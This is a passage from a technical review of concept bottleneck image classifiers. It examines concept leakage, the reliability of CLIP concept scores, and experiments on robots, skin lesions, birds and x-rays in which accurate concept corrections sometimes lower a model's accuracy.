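where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score of the classifiers trained on true labels, so that LEAK can't exceed 1. Concepts that have little to do with the class should predict it badly. If their scores predict it well, the scores contain something else. In the researchers' illustration, a model that has to tell men from women encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

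### Where wrong scores come from

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful if it minimises the expected error between its scores and the true concept labels on the task's images. Class accuracy isn't part of this definition. A projection can fail to meet the definition in different ways, depending on how its makers obtained the concept vectors.

If the concept vectors come from example images in another dataset, those images may look different from the ones in the task. A vector for "stripes" fitted on photographs of fabric may work badly on zebras. Borrowing a result from the theory of domain adaptation, the researchers bound the damage:

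error on the task ≤ error on the example images + ½ D + sampling term + λ

D measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both sets, which is negligible if the concept means the same thing in each. D can be estimated by training a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. This requires no concept labels for the task, so the warning is easy to obtain. But it gives only an upper limit on the error, because a classifier may separate the datasets by lighting or image quality, which needn't affect the concept.

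If the training targets come from a vision-language model instead, the images are the right ones but the labels contain errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that the pattern of these errors matters more than the amount. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a projection learns from many images, but the projection learns consistent ones. Their example is a labeller that always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, and CLIP's orange bills are the same kind of mistake. Adding training images with labels from the same source wouldn't remove consistent mistakes.

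### Accurate models with meaningless concepts

Tapli and colleagues deliberately removed the meaning from the concepts. They trained ordinary linear bottlenecks on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. One concept list held 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and another held words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate". The backbone was a ResNet-50, and SAIL, a vision-language model, provided the concept targets.

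Both lists gave more than 85% accuracy, compared with 87.96% for a linear model with relevant concepts written by GPT-3 and 91.30% for a classifier trained directly on the backbone's embedding. The spanning argument predicts such accuracy for long lists. But the explanations were useless, since the top five concepts for one picture were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle". Users also couldn't correct the score for a concept like "hboxpfschan", because there is no fact about whether a picture contains it.

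With the researchers' non-linear step in place, the choice of concept list began to affect accuracy. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, from 85.47% to about 60%. The researchers take this as evidence that the non-linear model really depends on its concepts. It does depend on them more than the linear model does, but 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. A text encoder assigns a vector to any string, and images from different classes can differ in their similarity to an arbitrary vector. Good accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after, even with the non-linear step.

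Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept list before training, which they call the goodness of concepts. For each image, they compute the similarity to every concept, standardise it, and keep the 100 highest values c₁ to c₁₀₀. A softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the measure is their entropy:

pⱼ = exp(cⱼ) / Σ exp(cᵢ),  H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

If all 100 values are equal, H is log 100, or about 4.61. If a few concepts stand out, it is lower, which the researchers take as the sign of a suitable list. They average H over all images. (A second version averages the similarities within each class before computing the entropy.)

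| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, SAIL | CUB, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

The measure works well with SAIL on ImageNet100, where an entropy of 3.660 is equivalent to 39 equally active concepts, compared with 96 for the random strings. It hardly works with CLIP, which most of these bottlenecks use. Relevant concepts and Roman-law terms score about the same on ImageNet100, and on CUB the Roman-law terms score better than the true bird attributes. The paper describes the separation as clear for every model it tested, but its figures for CLIP don't support this. It does warn, however, that users must judge a list separately for each vision-language model.

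In another test, the researchers made a list of three-quarters CUB attributes and one-quarter random strings, then removed concepts one at a time to lower the entropy. Random strings made up 17.9% of the removals, compared with 13.7% when concepts were removed at random. Random removal should pick the strings about 25% of the time, so both figures are hard to interpret.

Even where the entropy differs between the lists, it measures how concentrated the scores are, and concentrated scores can be wrong. A model that predicts an orange bill with high confidence gets a low entropy whatever colour the bill is.

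### Changing one word in a caption

A CLIP-based score also depends on how the text encoder represents the concept's name. If "red wing" and "black wing" had the same text embedding, every image would get the same score for both, and the final layer couldn't distinguish the two concepts.

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) tested how strongly text encoders respond to such differences. They generated captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and relations. They changed only a colour in 2,400 captions, such as red to blue, and only a spatial relation in 1,491, such as "on" to "beneath". They then compared the encoder's outputs for the original and changed captions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

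At the last layer of ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, the mean cosine between the representations of the original and flipped captions was 0.943 (about 19 degrees) for colour flips and 0.992 (about 7 degrees) for relation flips. For example, changing a caption so that a cup is under a table instead of on it barely changes CLIP's representation of the caption.

A small change in an embedding can still be informative if it always goes in the same direction. Garg and Shani tested this by training a linear classifier to read the colour or the relation from embeddings of the original captions, then applying it to the altered ones. For colours, its accuracy was 31 percentage points above chance, close to the 33 points that the same kind of classifier got from word counts. For relations, it was 7 points above chance, compared with 37 from word counts. The embeddings of SigLIP, a model similar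 to CLIP, moved twice as far after a relation flip, with a mean cosine of 0.984, but the classifier did no better on them, so the cosine alone is a poor guide to what a text embedding contains.

These results apply only loosely to concept names. The captions averaged about 37 words in up to five sentences, so the changed word was a small part of each, whereas it is half of "red wing". When the researchers cut the captions down to the altered sentence, the classifier recovered 52% of what word counts gave for relations, up from 18% on the same split of the data, and 98% for colours. Names of two or three words might do better still, but the researchers didn't test any. They also computed cosines before the projection that CLIP applies to compare text with images. Few concept names contain a spatial relation, as "brown streaks on the chest" does. Most name a part with a colour or shape, so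 the colour result is the relevant one for them.

One of their checks comes closer to a concept score because it uses images. For up to 500 captions, again long ones, they compared the photograph's CLIP similarity to the original caption with its similarity to the altered one. The original caption scored higher 61.6% of the time after a colour flip, 55.9% after a size flip and 34.0% after a relation flip. So even for colours, which the text encoder represents well, the wrong caption scored higher in 38% of cases.

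### Concepts that the scores do track

CLIP's scores are much better at separating classes that have a concept from classes that lack it. In the within-class test, "tail" and the other ImageNet concepts scored well over 4 points higher for their own class than for an unrelated one. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports a similar result for one bird species, the indigo bunting. Its scores for "a blue-gray body" were high and came from the part of the image containing the bird, while its scores for "a red face" were close to zero. Both results are correct, but the species has the first trait and lacks the second, so a score that only measured whether the bird was an indigo bunting would give the same result.

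Overall colour is probably one of the easier concepts. The text encoder preserves it, and CLIP identified a correct colour for the orange bird but applied it to too many parts. Selvaraj and colleagues' figures also rise as the concepts get easier, from the 312 fine-grained bird attributes to the 18 in RIVAL, though the cut-off problem affects all three figures.

Yang and colleagues checked some of these scores directly by asking annotators whether a concept applied to the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for it. This is a fair test of whether high scores can be trusted, but it leaves out the middle of the ranking, where a user is more likely to want to make a correction. Concept lists can also contain items that no score could track. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (2024), human raters judged only 66.83% of the concepts from *Language in a Bottle*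 to be visually discriminative, compared with 85.50% of the paper's own concepts. If a concept isn't visible, a user can't tell from the image what value to enter.

Selvaraj and colleagues infer from low concept accuracy that such models are hard to correct. That is plausible, but correcting a wrong score can either fix a prediction or break it. Suppose a model classifies a tiger cat correctly, partly because "tail" has a high score, although the tail is out of the frame. If the weight is 2 and the user lowers the score from 1.5 to 0, "tiger cat" loses 3 points, and the prediction may become wrong even though the correction is accurate. On another image, an equally wrong score for "orange bill" may have caused the model to predict the wrong species, in which case correcting it fixes the prediction. Concept accuracy, AUC and entropy can't distinguish these cases, because they depend only on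 the scores. Distinguishing them requires replacing the scores with true values and running the final layer again.

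## Controlled experiments that replace scores with true concept labels

Testing whether an accurate correction fixes a prediction requires the true value of every concept and, ideally, the rule that connects the concepts to the class. Photo datasets rarely include both, so Skirzyński and colleagues drew their own images. In their benchmark, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The robots are adapted from a study by Williams and Lombrozo of how explanations help people discover new concepts.

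### The robots and their labelling rule

The robots differ in features such as the mouth, ears, antennae, elbows and knees, and have one of ten foot shapes and one of six hand shapes. This makes 7,680 distinct robots, which the software can draw in 120 colour schemes. The experimenters choose the rule that decides a robot's type. *Concept Benchmark*, the PyPI page for an early release of the software, gives an example in which a robot with a closed mouth, pointy feet and knees is a Glorp, and any other robot is a Drent. The paper's rule differs from this default but also depends on only a few parts.

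Two features of the design matter for corrections. First, five of the foot shapes are pointy and five are flat, and the rule uses only that distinction, but someone labelling the pictures without knowing the rule would probably write down the exact shape. Second, the models see the robots at a resolution of only 32 pixels, where knees are so hard to make out that a trained detector gets them right about half the time. A person with a better view could therefore supply information the models lack.

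The researchers trained models on five sets of concepts:

- True concepts: seven yes-or-no features, including whether the feet are pointy.
- Discovered concepts: twelve features, with six specific foot shapes in place of pointy or flat. Some test robots have a foot shape that never occurs in training. All six foot concepts are then "absent", so even perfect answers don't reveal whether the foot is pointy.
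- CLIP-labelled concepts: the same twelve features, with labels from CLIP instead of true ones.
- Twelve concepts written by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Twelve CLIP-ranked words from a general vocabulary.

For the first two sets, the standard model is a supervised bottleneck. For the other three it is a label-free bottleneck.

Corrections come from three sources: one that always gives the true value, a simulated expert that is right 80% of the time, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answers questions about a larger, 224-pixel picture of the robot.

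### Which concepts get corrected, and to what value

No user would check every concept on every robot, so the benchmark needs a rule for choosing. Skirzyński and colleagues choose the concepts most likely to change the prediction. For a set S of concepts, they calculate its responsiveness:

resp(S) = Σₐ p(a | S) × 1[ŷ ≠ ŷᵃ]

The sum runs over every combination a of answers that a person could give about the concepts in S. The factor p(a | S) is the model's probability for those answers, and the last factor is 1 if the answers would change the predicted type and 0 if they wouldn't.

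Suppose the model gives "knees" a probability of 0.7 and predicts "Glorp", but would predict "Drent" if someone marked "knees" as absent. The responsiveness of "knees" is then 0.3. The rule corrects a robot only if its highest responsiveness is above 0.2, so it corrects this one. If the model had given "knees" a probability of 0.9, the responsiveness would have been 0.1 and the robot would have kept its original prediction, even if the model was wrong. With a budget of three, the rule picks the set of up to three concepts with the highest responsiveness. With a budget of "all", it corrects every concept, but only on robots above the threshold.

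In a supervised bottleneck, the true concept label can be entered directly as a 1 or a 0. Label-free scores have no fixed values for "present" and "absent", so the researchers use the percentile rule from the original bird experiments. They set the score to the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores if the concept is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

### Accurate answers and worse predictions

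With perfect answers, the supervised model on true concepts rises from 84.5% to 92.0% accuracy. The label-free model on CLIP-labelled concepts gets worse even though every correction is true. Its accuracy falls from 71.9% to 60.8% when up to one concept per robot is corrected, 57.3% with up to three, and 53.6% with all of them. The figures are averages over ten runs with different seeds, so a bad training run is unlikely to explain the drop.

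The two models differ in both the source of their labels and their concepts, with seven in one and twelve in the other. But the supervised model on the discovered concepts has the same twelve as the label-free model, and corrections help it too. Its accuracy is 77.6% before corrections, and perfect answers raise accuracy by an average of 27.7 points on the robots the rule selects. The choice of concepts therefore can't explain why the label-free model gets worse.

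In the supervised model, the researchers could trace the effect of corrections to a single concept. With up to one correction per robot on the true concepts, accuracy was 88.6% using the simulated expert's answers and 83.9% using the language model's, compared with 84.5% without corrections. The language model was right about knees for only 50% of robots, while the expert was right for 80%. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers about knees and changed nothing else, the expert's accuracy fell to 84.0% and the language model's rose to 88.5%. Better answers about a concept in the rule therefore led to better predictions, as they should.

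An earlier version of the paper has a related warning about weight edits. The researchers set the weight of "knees" to zero in the supervised model, which is tempting because its detector is no better than a coin flip. Accuracy on the training data barely changed, from 88% to 88.1%. But on the discovered concepts, the model with up to three corrections per robot had been 6.9 points ahead of an ordinary neural network, and after the weight edit it was 8 points behind. The weight had been of little use without corrections, but it was the only route by which a correct answer about knees could affect the prediction. (This experiment used one seed.)

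### Supplying the model's own answers

The label-free result could mean that the true values contradict what the final layer has learned about the concepts, or that replacing the scores does damage regardless of which answer is entered. To separate these explanations, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers. They entered "present" for each concept to which the model gave a probability above 0.5, and "absent" otherwise. This control uses the same robots and concepts, and changes only the number representing each concept, not whether it is marked present or absent.

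They also ran the control on the other architectures. CEM, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with learned vectors, one for "present" and another for "absent". ProbCBM also uses vectors but models its uncertainty about them. ECBM, an energy-based model, predicts the type from the image until someone makes a correction, and from the concepts afterwards. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that the rule selected, averaged over the three budgets. The last column subtracts the effect of the model's own answers from the effect of the true labels.

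| Concept set | Model | Own answers | True labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Supervised bottleneck | 0.0 | +25.4 | +25.4 |
| True | CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | +34.4 |
| True | ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | +18.5 |
| True | ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | +9.6 |
| CLIP-labelled | Label-free bottleneck | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| CLIP-labelled | CEM | −3.6 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| CLIP-labelled | ProbCBM | −13.8 | −9.7 | +4.1 |
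| CLIP-labelled | ECBM | −44.5 | −43.2 | +1.3 |
| Written by a language model | Label-free bottleneck | −7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |
| CLIP-ranked words | Label-free bottleneck | −5.2 | −5.2 | 0.0 |

On the CLIP-labelled concepts, the label-free model loses 11.3 points of accuracy when the values that replace its scores add no new information, about three-quarters of its loss with true labels. On the other two automated sets, the two losses are equal. Skirzyński and colleagues infer that corrections lower accuracy because they discard leakage, the extra information about the class in the continuous scores.

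The control shows that replacing the scores causes most of the damage. ECBM's results also fit the idea that replacing scores discards information, because a correction makes this model stop using the image, and it loses more than 40 points on the CLIP-labelled concepts.

But the last column points to a second problem. CEM drops even more than the label-free model when it receives its own answers on the true concepts, yet it gains 18 points when it receives true labels, which score 34 points higher than its own answers. In the label-free model, true labels do no better than the model's own answers on two sets and slightly worse on the third. A full explanation has to cover both the drop from replacing the scores and the failure of true labels to make up for it. Lost leakage could explain the drop. The failure of true labels suggests that the final layer's weights don't fit the named concepts,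 as we would expect if it learned them from scores that track something else.

The exact ties on the last two sets are harder to interpret. If the model was already right about nearly all the concepts that the rule selected, replacing its answers with true labels would change little, and the control would be a weak test of how the model responds to new information. The ties could also arise if the model was often wrong, but only about concepts with little weight.

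The size of the effect also depends on how many robots the rule selects. For the label-free model on CLIP-labelled concepts, average accuracy over the three budgets falls by 14.7 points on the whole test set, the same as on the selected robots alone, so the rule must have selected nearly every robot. For the supervised model, the same kind of comparison suggests that the rule selected about three in ten. Selecting predictions that are easy to change therefore leads to far more corrections for the label-free model, and a user who corrected fewer images would see a smaller overall loss.

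### Skin lesions and birds

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment on two real datasets, using the same rule for choosing corrections. One of them, Derm7pt, contains 2,045 images of skin lesions that clinicians have labelled for seven concepts, such as the pigment network. The model predicts whether a lesion is a melanoma.

| Derm7pt model | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | All |
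|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clinicians' labels (5 seeds) | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Label-free (3 seeds) | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 68.8% |

The two models are about equally accurate before correction but 15 points apart afterwards. The label-free model loses almost 10 points with two corrections per image, but less than 1 point when true labels replace all its concept scores. Someone who tested only full correction would conclude that corrections have little effect on this model, but a clinician who corrected only two concepts per image would make its predictions considerably worse.

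The second dataset is the first 25 species in CUB, about 1,400 photographs, with all 312 attributes. The label-free model starts at 84.8% and drops to 83.6% with one correction per image, 83.3% with ten, and 44.5% with all of them. With the same corrections, the model trained on human labels goes from 39.6% to 43.6%, 42.5% and 70.6%. These results come from one seed, so the small differences between one and ten corrections mean little, but the label-free model's 40-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

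Some of the "true" attribute labels are also surely wrong, because the researchers used the raw labels for each photograph without the clean-up that Koh and colleagues applied. These errors lower the supervised model's accuracy, which is very low to begin with, and may explain part of the label-free model's drop in accuracy. They are very unlikely to explain most of it, because substituting the same labels raised the supervised model's accuracy by 31 points.

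The supervised model gains more, but after someone has answered 312 questions about a photograph, it is still 14 points less accurate at classifying these birds than the label-free model with no help.

### Do the percentile values do harm?

The own-answer control removes score differences between images with the same answer, which is where leaked information would be. It also changes the size of the score, which can alter a prediction even if the score contains no leakage.

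Suppose a concept's training scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores above 0 count as "present". The average distance from 0 is then 0.80, while the 5th and 95th percentiles are −1.64 and 1.64. Replacing a score with the percentile that matches the model's own answer therefore roughly doubles the concept's usual effect on the logit.

An invented model has two such concepts, weighted 1 and 1.2 towards "Glorp", and no constant term. A robot scores 0.3 on the first and −0.8 on the second, for a total of −0.66, so the model predicts "Drent". A user then confirms that the first concept is present, which agrees with its positive score. The score becomes 1.64, the total rises to 0.68, and the prediction changes to "Glorp". If the user also confirms that the second concept is absent, the total falls to −0.33 and the prediction returns to "Drent".

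In this example, the harm comes from mixing scores of normal size with corrected scores that are twice as large, and it disappears once both concepts are corrected. The Derm7pt results have the same pattern. Discarded leakage alone doesn't explain them well, because correcting all seven concepts discards the most leakage but does the least damage. The fully corrected model may instead be predicting the more common diagnosis for nearly every lesion, which would also give it a respectable accuracy. For the robots with CLIP-labelled concepts, accuracy instead falls further at each budget, so mixing can't fully explain the harm there.

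Percentiles cause a different problem for rare concepts. Among 25 bird species, an attribute that only one species has appears in roughly 4% of the photographs. Even if the scores ranked every photograph perfectly, the 95th percentile would be the score of a bird without the attribute, yet the software would use that score for "present". For "absent", the software uses the 5th percentile, although a typical bird without the attribute scores near the middle of the range. Most of the 312 attributes are absent from any given photograph, so correcting all of them pushes hundreds of scores to their low extremes at once. Probably no training photograph gave the final layer similar inputs. This may be why ten corrections harmed the label-free model so little and 312 harmed it so much.

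Another version of the robot experiment gives stronger evidence that leakage is not the only cause. It was run on four seeds and uses the sparse rule, under which 87.5% of robots are Glorps. The table gives accuracy with perfect answers.

| Concept set | Model | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Supervised | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Discovered | Supervised | 80.8% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
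| CLIP-labelled | Label-free | 87.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| Written by a language model | Label-free | 87.5% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| CLIP-ranked words | Label-free | 87.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The label-free models start at 87.5% accuracy, which is what a model would get by answering "Glorp" every time. The earlier version of the paper confirms that they always answer "Glorp", because their concepts contain so little information about the robot's type. A model that gives every robot the same answer gets none of its accuracy from leakage, so a loss of leaked information cannot explain why accurate corrections lower its accuracy by as much as 30 points. The corrections must be turning correct answers of "Glorp" into wrong answers of "Drent".

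The earlier version attributes this to the corrected values being accurate but irrelevant to the task. Irrelevance alone can't explain it, because correcting a concept with zero weight has no effect. The final layer must have given these concepts some weight, and the corrected scores must have been large enough to change the prediction. On the concepts written by a language model, one correction does as much damage as twelve, which suggests that a single concept has most of the weight.

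The percentiles that Skirzyński and colleagues chose may cause some of the label-free model's accuracy loss, even though CEM and ProbCBM, which use learned vectors instead, also lose accuracy when they receive their own answers. A direct test would replace each score with the average score of the training images that have the same concept label. This would keep the corrected scores at their usual size while erasing the differences between images with the same label. If accuracy fell just as far, leakage would be the better explanation. Skirzyński and colleagues had the labels to do this, but they don't report such a test.

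### Why the supervised model loses nothing in the control

The supervised bottleneck's change of exactly 0.0 looks like evidence that training on true labels protects a model. Skirzyński and colleagues likewise attribute the bottleneck's gains from corrections to its final layer having learned from true concept values, as it did in the bird model that gained most in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

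The control result is zero simply because this model converts each concept to a yes or no before passing it to the final layer. If its detector gives "antennae" a probability of 0.6, the final layer receives a 1, and replacing that 1 with the model's own prediction leaves it at 1. The result would be zero regardless of how the final layer was trained. If the model had passed on the 0.6 instead, as many supervised bottlenecks do, replacing it with a 1 could have changed the model's final predictions.

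The rest of the table supports this reading. CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM also learned from true concept labels, and on the true concepts they lose between 11 and 16 points when they receive their own answers. The researchers also measured leakage on the discovered concepts, with one seed, as how much more information a predicted concept has about the robot's type than its true value does. Leakage was 0.052 for the supervised bottleneck and 0.002 for ECBM, yet in the control on those concepts ECBM loses 6.0 points and the supervised bottleneck loses none. The loss depends on how much a correction changes the input to the final layer. The leakage measurements don't cover the label-free models, so the evidence for leakage in those models comes from the control alone.

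The paper therefore explains why a supervised model can use corrections. But comparing −11.3 with 0.0 doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, because a label-free bottleneck that thresholded its scores before the final layer would also have a change of zero.

### Would retraining the final layer help?

One could easily build such a model without concept labels by thresholding the label-free scores, representing "present" and "absent" by the two percentile values, and training a new final layer on the result. Replacing the scores with the model's own answers would then do no harm. True answers might still not help, because the weights would come from the model's guesses about the concepts. If its guesses about knees were no better than chance, training would have no basis for giving "knees" a useful weight.

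Skirzyński and colleagues don't test this, but CEM comes close. CEM's training randomly replaces its concept values with the true ones, with a probability of 0.25, so its predictor learns to use them. On the CLIP-labelled concepts, it loses 3.6 points with its own answers and 1.0 with true labels, far less than the label-free bottleneck. Training with corrections may therefore prevent most of the harm without making corrections useful. It doesn't always prevent the harm, though, since ProbCBM trains with corrections at the same rate and still loses 13.8 and 9.7 points. For the sparse rule, the researchers attribute the loss to how ProbCBM learns its vectors for "present" and "absent", which is to match its concept detector and not to predict the type. When the detector can't detect a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical, so switching between them hardly changes the prediction.

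With concept labels, one could train the new final layer on the true values. If every concept on every image were then corrected, the prediction would no longer depend on the image, and the model would do exactly as well as a supervised one with the same concepts and final layer. On the 25 bird species, that suggests an accuracy of about 70%, much better than 44.5% but still below the 84.8% that the original model reaches without corrections. On uncorrected images, the new model would also have to rely on CLIP's yes-or-no guesses, which are often wrong.

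Most users will correct a few concepts and leave the rest, and there the outlook is less certain. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as the change in the model's average loss:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_S is the average loss after the true values replace the scores in S, and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. A positive η means that accurate corrections made the predictions worse. Training a model to predict well when all its concepts are corrected, as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, lowers the loss for the full set but doesn't directly constrain the loss after only two or five corrections. In their experiments, such training reduced the harm from full correction but didn't reliably prevent harm from partial correction.

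Verghese and colleagues also prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large damage even when the model very nearly meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. This happens because the correction changes one part of the final layer's input while the rest stays fixed. In an invented example, a detector sometimes mistakes elbows for knees, and another input to the final layer signals when this has happened. The final layer learns to assume the opposite of the detector's answer for "knees" whenever the signal is on. If a user corrects "knees", the signal stays on and the final layer reverses the right answer.

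To fix this, they add a second training term that penalises any increase in loss as corrections accumulate, so each additional correction should leave the average loss the same or lower. Together, the two terms substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections while preserving accuracy. Their main models are supervised hybrids with a residual path. A label-free final layer has the same weakness if it has learned to offset one wrong score with another, but both training terms need true concept labels.

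## Post-hoc and supervised bottlenecks compared under the same corrections

The label-free models that got worse when their concepts were corrected to the true labels differed from the supervised models both in being trained without concept labels and in using a frozen backbone. A post-hoc bottleneck fitted with true concept labels separates the effects of these differences, because it has the labels but still uses a frozen backbone.

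*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) compares a post-hoc bottleneck with a supervised one under the same corrections. The intended user was a doctor who sees patients one at a time, so the paper studies corrections to single images, not weight edits.

### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues call a model's response to corrections its intervenability, and define it as the average fall in the loss:

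intervenability = E[ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ]

Here y is the true class, ŷ is the prediction before the correction, ŷ′ is the prediction after it, and L is the loss. The average is over the images and the corrections made under a rule π. A positive value means that corrections help. For a fixed set of concepts, the value equals −η(S), where η(S) is the harm in Verghese and colleagues.

In an invented example with two images, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. On the first image, a correction raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.7, and the loss falls by 0.56. On the second, a correction lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, and the loss rises by 0.12. The intervenability, which is the average fall in loss, is 0.22, even though the second correction did slight harm.

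A low value isn't necessarily a fault. A good model shouldn't use concepts that are unrelated to the class, and the true values add nothing if the model already scores every concept correctly.

### Carrying a correction into a frozen network

The comparison also includes an ordinary network with no concept layer, so there is no score to overwrite. Laguna and colleagues get a correction into it in three steps. They first fit a probe q, which predicts the concepts from the activations z of an intermediate layer, using a small validation set with concept labels. They then search for new activations z′ that minimise

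λ L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

and run the remaining layers on the result. The list c′ holds the true values of the corrected concepts and the probe's own predictions for the others. The first term pulls the probe's output towards that list, and the second keeps the new activations close to the old ones, measured by Euclidean distance. The constant λ sets the balance.

The search resembles the earlier calculation of the edited embedding for "water" and "beach". It tends to preserve whatever else the activations encode, including information that isn't covered by any concept. However, the network may never produce the edited activations by itself. On synthetic data, many of them were already outside the usual range at λ = 0.4, and the main experiments used 0.8. On a set of animal photographs, corrections raised the network's AUROC when the search used Euclidean distance but slightly lowered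 it when the search used cosine distance.

A fourth model is the same network after fine-tuning. The layers up to z stay frozen, and the later layers learn to predict the class from activations edited so that a random half of the concepts are set to their true values.

### How the four models responded

The synthetic data consist of 50,000 examples, each with 30 binary concepts and a binary class. In one version, the 30 concepts determine the class. In the other, the class also depends on 90 concepts that the models never receive.

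AwA2, the animal dataset with 85 attributes, has 37,322 photographs of 50 species. The researchers also used CUB and two collections of chest x-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The x-ray models predict whether a radiograph shows any finding, from 13 concepts such as fracture and pneumonia. (Software had extracted these labels from radiologists' reports.)

Laguna and colleagues build the post-hoc bottleneck by fitting a probe to the concept labels and then training a classifier on the probe's outputs. Those outputs are probabilities, so it is already clear which value means "present". The table gives AUROC before any correction and uses the complete version of the synthetic data.

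| Data | Predicting | Post-hoc | Supervised | Untouched network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Concepts | 0.714 | 0.837 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Synthetic | Class | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| AwA2 | Concepts | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| AwA2 | Class | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Concepts | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Class | 0.801 | 0.765 | 0.789 | 0.808 |

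The researchers then corrected progressively larger random subsets of concepts and plotted class AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. The next table shows the direction of the plotted curves.

| Data | Post-hoc | Supervised | Untouched network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete concepts | Large gain | Large gain | Smaller gain | Large gain |
| Synthetic, 90 concepts hidden | Loss | Below the untouched network | Gain | Larger gain |
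| AwA2 | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain, to above the supervised model |
| CUB | Weaker than the fine-tuned network | Large gain | Gain | Larger gain |
| MIMIC-CXR | Slight gain, none or loss | Below the fine-tuned network | No gain | Gain |
| CheXpert | None or loss | Below the fine-tuned network | No gain | Gain |

The two synthetic rows are the most informative because they differ mainly in whether the class depends on hidden concepts. With a complete concept list, the post-hoc bottleneck responds to corrections almost as well as the fine-tuned network. With an incomplete list, accurate corrections make it perform worse. The post-hoc bottleneck had true concept labels in both cases, so this failure can occur without a vision-language model.

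Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage, meaning that the scores for the 30 listed concepts may also carry information about the 90 hidden ones. Replacing a score with the true value would erase that information. The untouched network's gain on the same data supports this explanation, since its edits leave most of the other information in place. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also supports it, reporting that supervised bottlenecks trained to leak less gained more from corrections than the other variants it tested. But Laguna and colleagues didn't run an own-answer control like the one Skirzyński and colleagues used in 2026. Without one, it's hard to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving ones and zeros to a classifier that learned from uncertain probabilities.

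In a side experiment, supervised bottlenecks were also trained in sequence, so that the classifier learned only from predicted concepts, as it does in the post-hoc model. On the complete synthetic data and on MIMIC-CXR, these models responded to corrections about as well as the jointly trained ones. Learning from predicted concepts is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason the post-hoc model does badly on x-rays. The backbone is a more likely cause, because it learns the concepts in the supervised model but has learned only the class in the post-hoc model.

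Adding a residual path to the post-hoc bottleneck raised its performance slightly but, as expected from the algebra, did not significantly change the slope of the curves.

It is odd that corrections don't work well on the x-rays. A radiograph with a fracture has a finding, so the true concept values should determine the label in most cases, which makes a badly incomplete concept list a less obvious explanation. Poor concept prediction does not explain the result, because the post-hoc model's concept AUROC is about 0.71 on both MIMIC-CXR and the complete synthetic data, yet corrections work well only on the synthetic data.

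The results on AwA2 and CUB make every model look better than it is. All images of a species share the same concept labels in these experiments, so a correction can mark a tail as present when the photograph doesn't show one, and the full list of true values nearly identifies the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found almost no difference between methods under corrections on AwA2. The raw bird labels that Skirzyński and colleagues used don't identify the species as easily.

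The supervised bottleneck also had more concept labels. It learned from labels for the whole training set, while the post-hoc bottleneck had labels only for the validation set. In the synthetic case, these sets had 30,000 and 10,000 examples. With a smaller validation set, both the post-hoc model and a supervised bottleneck trained on the same few examples responded considerably less to corrections. The fine-tuned network still responded well with only 50 examples.

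Labels alone don't explain the fine-tuned network's advantage. Laguna and colleagues gave the same labels to two other fine-tuned versions of the network. One learned to predict the concepts alongside the class, and the other received concept values as extra inputs. On the synthetic data with hidden concepts, both gained less from corrections than the network without fine-tuning. The successful version was also trained on edited activations, which is consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga's later advice to train models on corrected concepts.

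### When CLIP supplies the correct values

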